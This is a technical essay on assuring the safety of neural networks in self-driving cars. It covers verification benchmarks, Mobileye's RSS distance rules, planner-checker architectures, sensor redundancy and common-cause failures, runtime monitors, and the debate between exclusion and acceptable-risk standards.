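But the numbers do not rule out a move into the occupied lane. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds. Even the best network outputs 0.47 m/s for some input, and at that speed the car would cross in about 7.5 seconds. A limit on the mean can also be met when one of the predicted options is dangerous. If the predictor gives equal weight to staying in the lane and to moving left at 3 m/s, the mean is only 1.5 m/s. The proof limits only one quantity, and a safety engineer still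 has to show that this limit prevents a collision.

A proof about the moving car needs a model of its motion as well. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the goal for an emergency brake as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe states. If the car starts in a safe state, braking must keep it in one. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is safe for another period of acceleration if the gap exceeds

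v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)² / (2b)

where v is the speed, T the time until the next decision, a the acceleration and b the braking deceleration. At 25 m/s, with T = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², this comes to about 87 metres. The remaining task is to prove that the network never chooses to accelerate when the gap is smaller.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applied this kind of method to straight motorway driving, using equations for the vehicles' continuous movement. It identified every situation in which two networks trained in a standard motorway simulator behaved unsafely. As long as the traffic model is correct, there can be no other cause of a collision. The same conditions can also serve as a check outside the network.

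These controllers have few inputs, and each has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, so an engineer can write a single rule that covers every situation. Perception networks receive pixels, and the proofs for them are much more limited.

The traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition gave discouraging results. The three networks recognise 43 kinds of German sign, two of them with an accuracy of more than 95%. For each network, the proposers chose three images at random and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps. No tool proved any of the resulting 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. At least 18 of these counterexamples change no pixel value by more than 5 steps. The networks were unusual because their weights were all +1 or −1, which saves energy in a car. Nothing in their description suggests that anyone had trained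 them to be robust.

Results were better for a reduced version of the object detector YOLO that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, so the detector could satisfy it while also reporting objects that aren't there. The images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a 1920 by 1080 camera image has about 767 times as many pixels.

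### What a developer can write down

A proof covers only the property written down. "No change of up to 2/255 alters the answer for this image" is a precise statement about numbers, but "The network recognises every pedestrian" is not, because nobody can define in pixels which images show a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton call the difference between the intended function and the specified one the "semantic gap". Better solvers don't close this gap, because it arises in the specification, before the solver starts.

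Proofs for 10,000 labelled test images cover only a small region around each one, and the next image from a moving car will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. A developer could also compute a certificate for each new image during driving, but it would only show that small changes to the image do not alter the network's answer. The answer could still be wrong, because a network that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every similar image can receive a valid certificate.

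One way to bring proofs closer to the road is to describe changes that actually occur there, known as semantic changes. In the small network, suppose a change in brightness shifts both inputs by the same amount b. Then x₁ − x₂ stays at 0.5, and

y = 1 − max(0, 0.5 + 2b)

This is positive for every b from −0.5 to 0.2, so the answer stays correct even under strong darkening. If the two inputs can change independently, a change of 0.3 in x₂ is enough to make it wrong. A proof limited to realistic combinations can therefore cover much larger changes. If the brightness of the fog is fixed and all objects are equally far away, the fog formula for a whole image also has just one unknown, the share of light that gets through.

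Camera movements are harder to describe. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. The movements are tiny, for example 10 micrometres forwards or backwards. A car at 50 km/h travels about 69,000 times as far between two images taken at 20 per second. The benchmark also replaces the movement with a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values, so the proof has to cover many images that no camera movement could produce.

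When no formula describes an image change, a learned model can generate it. This generative network turns a few numbers into an image, and the verifier treats it and the network under test as one large network. In one benchmark, the generator shears handwritten digits (slants them sideways). Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another, it generates the view from an aircraft's camera on a taxiway, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Nine tools proved 59 of 60 properties of the steering network and refuted the other.

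In the example closest to driving, a generator network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and four other numbers control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and its estimate must stay within a narrow range around the chosen distance. The best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and refuted 12. A refutation doesn't show which network was wrong, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

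A successful proof has a similar weakness, because it covers only the images that the generator can produce. These images are 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the generator learned from recordings what a vehicle looks like. If the recordings contain no overturned lorry, the generator probably can't produce one, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

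## Keeping a network's errors from reaching the controls

Developers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the car so that the mistake does no harm, much as a fuse cuts the current in a short circuit before the wiring burns. The equivalent in a car is a component between the network and the brakes that is simple enough for engineers to verify.

### A checker that can overrule the planner

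Usually, a complex planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path several times a second, and a much simpler checker compares the path with a few rules, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. The car follows the path if it satisfies the rules; otherwise, a fallback program brakes the car or steers it to a safe place. Control engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to one set of such rules, cites an early use of the pattern for upgrading control software while the system was running.

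The proof then has to cover only the checker and the fallback. The planner can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and its developers can retrain it every six weeks, because the guarantee holds for any path it proposes. But the guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so a checker that tests only following distance will not stop a car from driving past a row of cones.

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a supplier's description of vehicle electronics, presents a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. It has a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system and a decision system that chooses between the primary and the fallback. If the four run on separate hardware, one broken computer can't disable both the primary system and the system monitoring it. TTTech Auto adds that after a failure, a car can reach a safe place, such as an emergency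 lane, more quickly than an aircraft can.

Reaching that place may still be difficult. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, needs 3.75 seconds and 56 metres to stop, and may then be standing in a motorway lane. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore makes the fallback part of normal planning. MPC stands for model predictive control, a method that repeatedly calculates the best commands for the next few seconds. The planner may choose only commands that leave the fallback workable, even if the estimated position is wrong by a stated amount. On a motorway, for example, the car might have to keep a route to the hard shoulder open.

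### A safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker come from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty of care into a mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

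For the first rule, they calculate how much distance a car needs if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols mean:

- d: the smallest safe gap between the two cars
- v_r: the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance
- v_f: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the response time of the rear car
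- a: the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b_r: the braking that the rear car is certain to achieve afterwards
- b_f: the hardest braking expected of the front car

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. It needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops after 56.3 metres, so the gap has to be at least

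15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | 83 m |
| Rear car certain to brake at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Rear car certain to brake at only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 141 m |
| Front car can stop on the spot | 139 m |

Under RSS, a gap shorter than this distance is dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a for the duration ρ, after which it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. A car that starts from a safe gap has enough room to respond when the gap becomes too small, so it reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that another project used to check motorway controllers, to confirm the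 result for cars following one another. It also converted the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

Larger gaps between cars reduce traffic flow. With cars 5 metres long and gaps of 83 metres, a lane carries about 1,230 cars an hour at 30 m/s. With gaps of 45 metres, it would carry 2,160, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye note that drivers on motorways often keep much less than 45 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into an 83-metre gap. The researchers want regulators to set the assumed values because more cautious ones make the guarantee hold more often but also make the car more of an obstacle.

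RSS also aims only to keep the car from causing collisions, so some can still happen. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light and the car is already too close to stop, the car hits the pedestrian but is not responsible under the rules. The car may also assume that nobody will suddenly run out from behind a parked vehicle. Nolte and colleagues use this same case to show what a specification can omit. The developers of RSS considered it but treated it as something a careful driver may disregard, since a car that allowed for every hidden pedestrian would hardly move.

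### A correct rule with a wrong distance

The formula requires the true gap and speeds, but the car usually estimates these with a neural network. Suppose the gap is 60 metres but the network reports 90. The checker classifies the situation as safe and does nothing. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 49 km/h, despite behaving just as the formula assumes. If the network misses the front car, the checker has no gap to calculate. In both cases the proof remains valid, but it doesn't apply to the actual situation on the road.

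Small errors can be just as serious. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane. If the vehicle's estimated position is wrong by 5 metres sideways, or 3.3% of the distance, the software may place it on the roadside. The car would have to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately to stop in time, but neither the planner nor the checker would trigger braking for a vehicle outside the lane.

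Mobileye therefore treats failures of perception separately from failures of the driving policy, the part that decides what to do. Which matters more depends on how common each is. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that failures of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, dominated the risk in a model of intersections, because faulty perception usually led to an accident only if the policy also failed in the same situation. This result follows partly from the failure rates chosen. If the policy fails in 1 of 10,000 hazards when perception is right and in 1 of 10 when it is wrong, perception errors add little risk as long as they occur in only 1 of 100,000 hazards. If they occur in 1 of 100, they cause about ten times as many accidents as policy failures alone.

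A checker is therefore more useful if it has its own picture of the road. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tests an architecture with several channels, each with its own picture of the surroundings. The system checks one channel's path against another's picture. In one simulated case, the first channel places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second places them dangerously close to it. The first channel's path looks safe in its own picture but leads to a collision in the second's, so the system rejects it.

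The comparison system, which used RSS, was safe, but it could not keep the car in service in either test where an object stayed ahead of the car, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². A three-channel Safety Shell needed such hard braking in only one test, at starting speeds above 10 m/s. The Safety Shell's developers chose these few scenarios themselves, so the results show that a second representation of the road can help, but not how often it would help in traffic.

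To check whether a path is free, the second channel may only need to detect that something solid is in the way, without deciding whether it is a lorry or a cow. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses this difference in method by combining several AI perception systems, which feed a voting mechanism, with a separate fallback path that uses no AI. Such a fallback can detect a solid object that was missing from the training data, but it is less suited to a flat stretch of floodwater or a police officer's hand signal.

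### Two channels and a common cause

A second channel can reduce the number of missed objects enormously if it fails independently. Suppose each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 10,000. With independent errors, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. Reliability engineers write β for this share and p for the miss rate of one channel:

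P(both miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million. The second adds less than 0.01 in a million. The joint rate is about 500 times the rate for independent channels, although 95% of the misses have separate causes.

| Miss rate of each channel | Both miss, independent | Both miss, 5% common cause | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 51 in a million | 51 |
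| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 in a million | 5 in a million | 501 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 5,001 |

The more reliable the individual channels are, the larger the share of joint failures that comes from common causes. Making both channels ten times more reliable reduces the rate at which they fail together only tenfold, and removing nine tenths of the common causes has about the same effect. Adding a third channel doesn't protect against a cause that affects all three.

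Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their safety target on redundancy of this kind. They want a safety-critical perception error no more than once in a billion hours, which no developer can test directly. Instead, they propose three subsystems with different technology and a majority vote. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same limit for reporting a false one, the vote goes wrong with a probability of at most

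6·c·p²

The factor c measures how much the errors depend on each other and equals 1 if they are independent. In that case, each subsystem may fail once in about 77,000 hours, and the researchers conclude that on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to test each one.

This conclusion depends on c staying small. If 5% of the failures have a common cause, c is about 0.05/p, so it grows as the subsystems improve, and the limit becomes 0.3·p. To meet the target by this calculation, each subsystem could fail only once in 300 million hours, which eliminates most of the saving in test hours.

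The argument for a small c comes from physics. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, and a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. Cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there when its light reflects off particles in the air, so a vote between the sensors could still be right. This is plausible for weather, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report no measurements of how often the sensors fail together. Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to physics. If the training data for both the camera's and the lidar's networks contained no overturned lorries, both networks may miss one. An outdated map or a misleading instruction to data labellers can also affect both channels.

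The evidence is less favourable for networks that look at the same image. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead one network, and 43% of the time these also misled a network trained on different images of digits. If 43% of ordinary misses were shared in this way, two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss 43 in a million. The shared fraction should be lower in traffic, because nobody selects the images to cause errors. But the experiment shows that separate training data alone do not make two networks independent.

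A developer could measure the dependence directly. Showing that both channels miss the same pedestrian less than once in 100 million takes about 300 million pedestrians without a joint miss. A much easier test is to collect known misses of one channel and count how often the other also missed. Sixty such cases without a shared miss would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are shared. Showing full independence, with a shared rate of one in 10,000, would require 30,000 such cases, and finding them again means observing about 300 million pedestrians. The easier test can therefore reveal a serious common cause, but it can't justify multiplying the two channels' miss rates.

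If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for false detections from either one. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous at high speed with a car close behind, which is why Mobileye's researchers prefer a majority vote.

### Alarms during driving

During driving, a runtime monitor tries to detect when a network may be wrong. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested several monitors on DAVE-2, the Nvidia steering network, in a simulator at 30 mph. The test set contained 265 failures, in which the car left the road because of snow, fog, rain or darkness, or because the researchers had deliberately damaged the network's training.

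The best monitor was an ensemble, a group of networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. If their steering angles differ widely, the monitor raises an alarm. Another method, dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and compares the results. SelfOracle, an older monitor, uses a network that learned to reproduce images of sunny roads, so an image it reproduces badly is probably unfamiliar. ThirdEye analyses which parts of the image influence the steering network.

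| Monitor | Alarms that preceded a failure | Failures that an alarm preceded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% |

These are averages for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure. The ensembles were also fast, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image with five networks and 17.7 with fifty. They did less well at early warning in moderately bad weather, where the ensemble of 50 detected only 70% of failures three seconds ahead and 72% of its alarms were justified. In the other 30% of failures, the networks disagreed too little to raise an alarm, although the car was about to leave the road. This is further evidence that networks trained on the same data make some of the same mistakes.

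Grewal and colleagues report that three seconds are enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph in this simulator. A car travelling at 30 m/s could not stop in that time.

The share of justified alarms would also be much lower in ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer than in the test set. The researchers set the ensembles' threshold so that about 0.1% of observation periods in good conditions would cause a false alarm. With one-second periods, that is one false alarm every 17 minutes. A car that gets into real danger once in 10,000 hours would have about 36,000 false alarms in that time. The ensembles often raised no false alarms in the experiment, but the researchers counted false alarms on only three drives in sunshine. A monitor with this threshold could reasonably slow the car a little at each alarm, but not trigger an emergency stop.

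Other monitors detect unfamiliar images without predicting a failure. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, tested the simplest kind, which raises an alarm when the network assigns a low probability to its own answer. They gave a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes both CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar photographs from another dataset. With a threshold that falsely rejected 5% of the familiar images, the monitor caught only 28% of the unfamiliar ones. To catch 95%, it had to reject about 57% of the familiar images. The test was hard because some of the "unfamiliar" photographs also showed animals and vehicles, but some of the network's most confident answers were also wrong.

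A second monitor, tested on simulated roads, had learned what a sunny motorway looks like and separated such images from those of foggy motorways and city streets without error. Fog and city surroundings change the whole image, but a child behind a parked car changes only a few pixels of an otherwise familiar scene, so a monitor of this kind may not flag it as unusual. It also can't detect the network's mistakes on familiar images.

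Henriksson and colleagues ask whether having one network supervise another helps. Because both networks can fail from a common cause, the benefit depends on whether the supervisor fails in the same situations as the network it supervises. If the fallback works, a supervisor that misses 30% of failures still prevents the other 70%. This reduction is useful, but it does not rule out failures.

Developers also have to decide how large an error the planner should tolerate before the monitor intervenes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors* describes this as a trade-off. If the planner tolerates errors of up to 20 metres in the distance to the car ahead, it has to increase its safe gap from 83 to 103 metres. With a tolerance of 5 metres, the car can drive closer, but the monitor will trigger the fallback more often.

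### Driving only where the system works

The simplest way to prevent a known failure is to keep the car out of the conditions in which it occurs. Waymo did this by keeping its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, and later by suspending freeway trips. Restrictions like these on the operational design domain take effect within hours and need no new network.

Excluding some driving conditions reduces availability, the share of time in which the car can drive. Suppose fog and heavy rain account for 5% of driving hours but 40% of dangerous failures. Without those hours, the failure rate per hour falls by 37%, and the service loses 5% of its time. That may be worthwhile. If the same 40% of failures were spread over half of all hours, avoiding them would halve the service and increase the failure rate in the hours that remain. The timing of the lost hours also matters, which an average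 doesn't show. A storm stops every car in a city at once, perhaps when passengers need them most.

Developers can often limit speed instead of stopping the car. Suppose a network can reliably detect a stationary car in fog only within 60 metres. With the values used above, the RSS formula gives a safe speed of about 67 km/h. At 108 km/h, the car would need a detection range of 139 metres. The car can still complete the trip at the lower speed, but it takes about 60% longer.

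A restriction works only if the car can detect when it applies. A map gives the road type and speed limit, and the operator can follow a weather forecast, but the car needs a monitor to detect fog that begins mid-trip. Developers also can't restrict other people. A motorway planner's ODD may rule out pedestrians, but someone may still walk away from a broken-down car. A restriction can prevent a situation on the road only if it sets a condition the car itself controls, such as its own speed.

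### How companies combine the measures

Mobileye uses almost all of these methods. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes its two completely separate self-driving systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a later set of slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, adds a way to combine systems when a majority vote has no clear meaning, for instance when three systems each draw the lane in a slightly different place. A primary system proposes a lane, a guardian checks whether the proposal is valid, and a fallback supplies another if it isn't.

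The combination fails in three cases, each requiring two failures: the primary and the guardian are both wrong, the primary and the fallback are both wrong, or the guardian rejects a good proposal and the fallback is wrong. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in a million hours. But if 5% of the primary's failures also cause the guardian to fail, this adds about 50 failures in a million hours. The slides state the independence assumption but include no measurement of it.

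They also explain why Mobileye does not rely on a single end-to-end network. A network that imitates human drivers learns what most of them do, and most roll slowly past stop signs instead of stopping. A single network trained on all sensors together may also fail to use them as backups for one another. In a mathematical example with two simple sensors and a complicated one, joint training stays at the error rate of a single sensor for a very long time, whereas separate training followed by a vote quickly does better. The example has only five input variables, so it proves that the problem can arise but not that any competitor's network has it. It is consistent with the driving tests by Sahu and colleagues, in which blurred camera images impaired a combined network even though its lidar was undisturbed. Mobileye nevertheless includes an end-to-end output as one of several redundant parts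 of its own system.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require that the complete car fail no more often than human drivers and pose no unreasonable risk. The machine-checked proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* supports the mathematics of the following distance, but it does not cover how often the sensors report the wrong distance.

**Waymo** also combines separate components, and the Mobileye slides class it as a "lidar-centric" system of this type. According to *Argus* (2025), which proposes a safety monitor for end-to-end driving, Waymo's cars carry redundant hardware that can take over immediately after a fault. This protects against a broken computer but would not have helped on the flooded road in April 2026, where the car detected the water and drove on. Waymo has the strongest outside evidence of any of these companies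 because IIHS compared its crash rate with that of human drivers. That comparison covers the whole car, so it can't separate the effects of redundancy, a checker and the choice of roads.

**Nvidia** supplies computers and driving software to carmakers. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a design in which a learned end-to-end system and a conventional one run side by side, and an evaluator hands over to the conventional system when its confidence in the learned one is too low. This is the planner-and-checker pattern with an entire driving system as the fallback. How well it protects the car depends on how well the evaluator detects situations that the learned system handles badly. The monitors tested by Grewal and colleagues still missed failures at this task.

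**Wayve and Tesla** rely mainly on end-to-end learning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that nobody can write rules for every rare situation, and that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming. The inability to cover every rare situation is a real weakness of hand-written planners, and a checker with five rules doesn't remove it. The argument about trained networks describes what they can do, but it doesn't set a limit on how often they fail to do it.

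The Mobileye slides describe Tesla's system as "camera only". If so, the system can compare its cameras to catch errors caused by dirt on one lens, but fog or a low sun can affect several cameras at once, and there is no other type of sensor to check them against. In the version Tesla sells to private owners, the driver has to supervise the system, catch its errors and take over when necessary. The driver takes time to react, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel lacks this safeguard.

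The slides also use public data to argue that Tesla's software is improving only slowly, but this is a competitor's interpretation. The slides give no failure rate for Waymo, Tesla or Mobileye itself.

Researchers are trying to add safeguards to end-to-end networks without returning to hand-written planners. *DriveSafer* (2026) penalises dangerous paths during training and steers the network away from them during planning. This reduced catastrophic failures, meaning plans that score zero, by 48% on NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving plans. The method has not yet been used to drive a real car.

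## Whether the standard should be exclusion or acceptable risk

Checkers, second channels and monitors all let some errors through, so somebody has to decide how much danger may remain when a car starts carrying passengers. To conclude that the design must exclude every dangerous behaviour, one needs a moral principle or a practical argument in addition to the limits of testing.

The moral principle is that developers may not expose people to a lethal behaviour they could have ruled out. This is plausible only if "could" means "could without an unreasonable burden". A developer could rule out nearly all fatal collisions with pedestrians by limiting the car to walking pace, but nobody demands that. British workplace safety law has long worked this way, requiring employers to reduce a risk until the burden of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

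In this form, the principle is a standard of acceptable risk, but it can still require exclusion in some cases. Suppose a simple check against a list of road closures would keep robotaxis out of most work zones. A low crash rate wouldn't excuse an operator who left the check out, because the remaining danger was easy to remove.

The practical argument for exclusion is that no feasible test can show that failures are rare enough. It holds for deaths but not for injuries, because Waymo's fleet takes about a week to drive the distance needed for the failure-free injury test.

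### Guarantees first

The best-known advocates of design guarantees include Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who wrote the RSS rules, and formal-methods researchers such as Cheng and colleagues. Unlike a mileage record, a proof about a checker remains valid when the developer retrains the planner.

Perhaps the best argument for a guarantee is that it can also make testing easier. "The car never causes a rear-end collision" is untestable because it covers every possible traffic situation. RSS derives it from a few assumptions that are easier to test, for instance that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that the car's own brakes achieve at least 4 m/s². Engineers can measure braking on a test track, with as many tyres and road surfaces as they like.

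But RSS also assumes that the car knows the true gap, and checking that assumption brings back the problem of rare perception errors. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) argues that formal proofs of safety cannot be expected at this stage for complex driving networks. Developers often take an already-checked general-purpose network and train it further for their own task, which changes the parameters, so any earlier proof no longer applies. Ullrich and colleagues even doubt that a general proof is a coherent goal, because developers use networks for relationships too complex to write down.

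Ullrich and colleagues propose "data-driven" assurance instead. Training data contain implicit assumptions about the road, and developers should compare these with the data that arrive during driving. If the two diverge, the developers either restrict where the car may drive or change the system. Ullrich and colleagues accept that this process has to begin in simulation rather than with dangerous experiments on public roads.

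Their objection is strong against trying to prove an entire driving network safe, but much weaker against a proof about a checker with five rules. Data-driven assurance has the same difficulty with rare events as other kinds of testing. Even the RSS developers don't ask for exclusion everywhere, since they permit a small rate of perception errors.

### A measured benefit over human drivers

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. It called this a positive balance of risks, and said that if the balance is fundamentally positive, technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the vehicles.

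An acceptable-risk standard measures what matters to people on the road, and it makes the harm from waiting visible. If automated cars had driven a tenth of all American miles in 2013 and been 20% less deadly than human drivers, about 650 fewer people would have died that year. Kalra and Groves of RAND developed this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, and found that waiting led to more deaths in nearly all its scenarios.

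The argument depends on the cars already being safer, which the developer has to show. If they were 20% more deadly, the same release would cause about 650 additional deaths a year.

The number of deaths that delay would cause depends heavily on the size of the fleet. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet drives about 208 million miles a year, over which human drivers at the 2013 rate would be involved in about 2.3 deaths. Keeping such a fleet off the road would therefore lead to less than half an additional death a year if it is 20% less deadly than human drivers, and about 1.8 if it is 80% less deadly. A fleet driving a tenth of all American miles would save far more lives, but it would also cover the 11 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement in about two weeks. Delay therefore causes the most deaths when the fleet is large enough to gather evidence quickly. This favours expanding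 the fleet gradually, as its record improves, over both a long ban and an immediate mass release.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and the automated cars that replace them kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 25%, and the pedestrians never chose to use the service. Some harm doesn't appear in crash figures. Nolte and colleagues cite work by Koopman and Widen for a broader definition that includes flawed interactions with emergency responders, such as a robotaxi holding up an ambulance.

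The ethics commission did not consider a positive balance sufficient. It put the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations and wanted the technology designed so that critical situations do not arise. Waymo's published record is the best evidence for the measured benefit, but the company has also described a broader safety case for its release decisions.

### A safety case

In a safety case, the writers state a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this district", and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. They also list the assumptions the argument depends on. An assessor can then challenge a particular step instead of accepting or rejecting the whole argument. The safety researchers Simon Burton and Philip Koopman are prominent advocates of combining design, test and field evidence in this way.

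Koopman's case for rigorous engineering, as Nolte and colleagues report, is Bayesian. Such engineering gives good reason to believe that a system is safe before validation begins, and tests then confirm or refute that belief. He says machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional sequence in which each design step has a matching test. Zhao and colleagues calculated that such prior confidence can greatly reduce the test miles needed.

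In Burton and Herd's model, which Nolte and colleagues adopt, the argument about a learned component has three parts. Developers have to show that they have described the inputs and the task adequately, that the datasets cover this description, and that the trained model performs well enough.

According to Nolte and colleagues, only the arguments about datasets and model performance are specific to AI, because a hand-written program also needs a description of its inputs and task. They therefore recommend starting with the vehicle's behaviour, for example "the car passes parked vehicles too fast", and then asking whether a broken chip, a sensor's limits or a network might cause it. One analysis can then serve functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety.

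Developers measure a detector by the share of objects it finds, while the public is interested in collisions. Nolte and colleagues cite Troubitsyna and others, who call for research that connects the two measures. A rise in detection from 98% to 99% could halve the danger, or leave it unchanged if the additional detections are all of distant people.

In the German project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), which ran from 2019 to 2022, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked on a safety argument for a pedestrian detector. They used computer-generated street scenes, in which researchers know every person's exact position and can vary one factor at a time. Results from artificial images may not carry over to real ones.

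Critics can reply that a safety case is written by people who want approval, and that a persuasive document can hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was already safe. Confidence is also easy to overstate when an argument has many parts. If it depends on ten claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%.

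Independent assessors reduce the first problem, and evidence from the road can expose a false claim. Neither helps much if claims are too vague to refute, so claims should contain numbers.

### A fragment for pedestrian detection

From their example of a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, Nolte and colleagues derive a competency, responding to hidden pedestrians and cyclists, and a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. A safety case for a street with parking lanes might contain the following fragment, in which all the numbers are invented:

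| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | At up to 30 km/h on a dry road, the car stops before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles at least 10 metres ahead |
| Design evidence | A simple program outside the network limits the speed beside parked vehicles; the training data contain labelled hidden areas; the car brakes if either the camera network or a separate lidar channel reports an obstacle |
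| Test evidence | Brake tests; 3,000 staged cases in which the camera network always detected the pedestrian in time; 60 known misses by the camera network, all of which the lidar channel caught |
| Assumptions | The car starts braking within 0.5 seconds and achieves 6 m/s²; the tests resemble real streets; the fleet meets one such pedestrian every 10,000 miles; the car recognises a wet road |
| Residual risk | Both channels miss the same pedestrian; the pedestrian appears less than 10 metres ahead; an assumption is false |

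The distance in the claim follows from the assumptions about braking. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, the car needs

8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / (2 × 6) ≈ 10 metres

By the rule of three, the 3,000 staged cases show with 95% confidence that the camera network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. The fleet meets 10,000 such pedestrians in 100 million miles, so the camera alone would allow up to 10 collisions. If 5% of these were fatal, they would cause up to 0.5 deaths, which is nearly half the human rate of 1.09 and too much for a single type of accident.

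The lidar channel improves the result considerably. Sixty misses by the camera network, all caught by lidar, show with 95% confidence that lidar misses fewer than 5% of the pedestrians the camera misses. Together they miss fewer than one pedestrian in 20,000, which gives at most 0.025 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 2% of the human rate. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because the limits on the camera's and lidar's miss rates each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

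The weakest point is the source of the 60 misses, and an assessor should ask about it first. The 3,000 staged cases produced none, so the developers have to collect them elsewhere, perhaps from recordings of ordinary traffic. They are then assuming that lidar works as well between parked cars, where a bumper may hide most of a child, as it does where the misses were collected.

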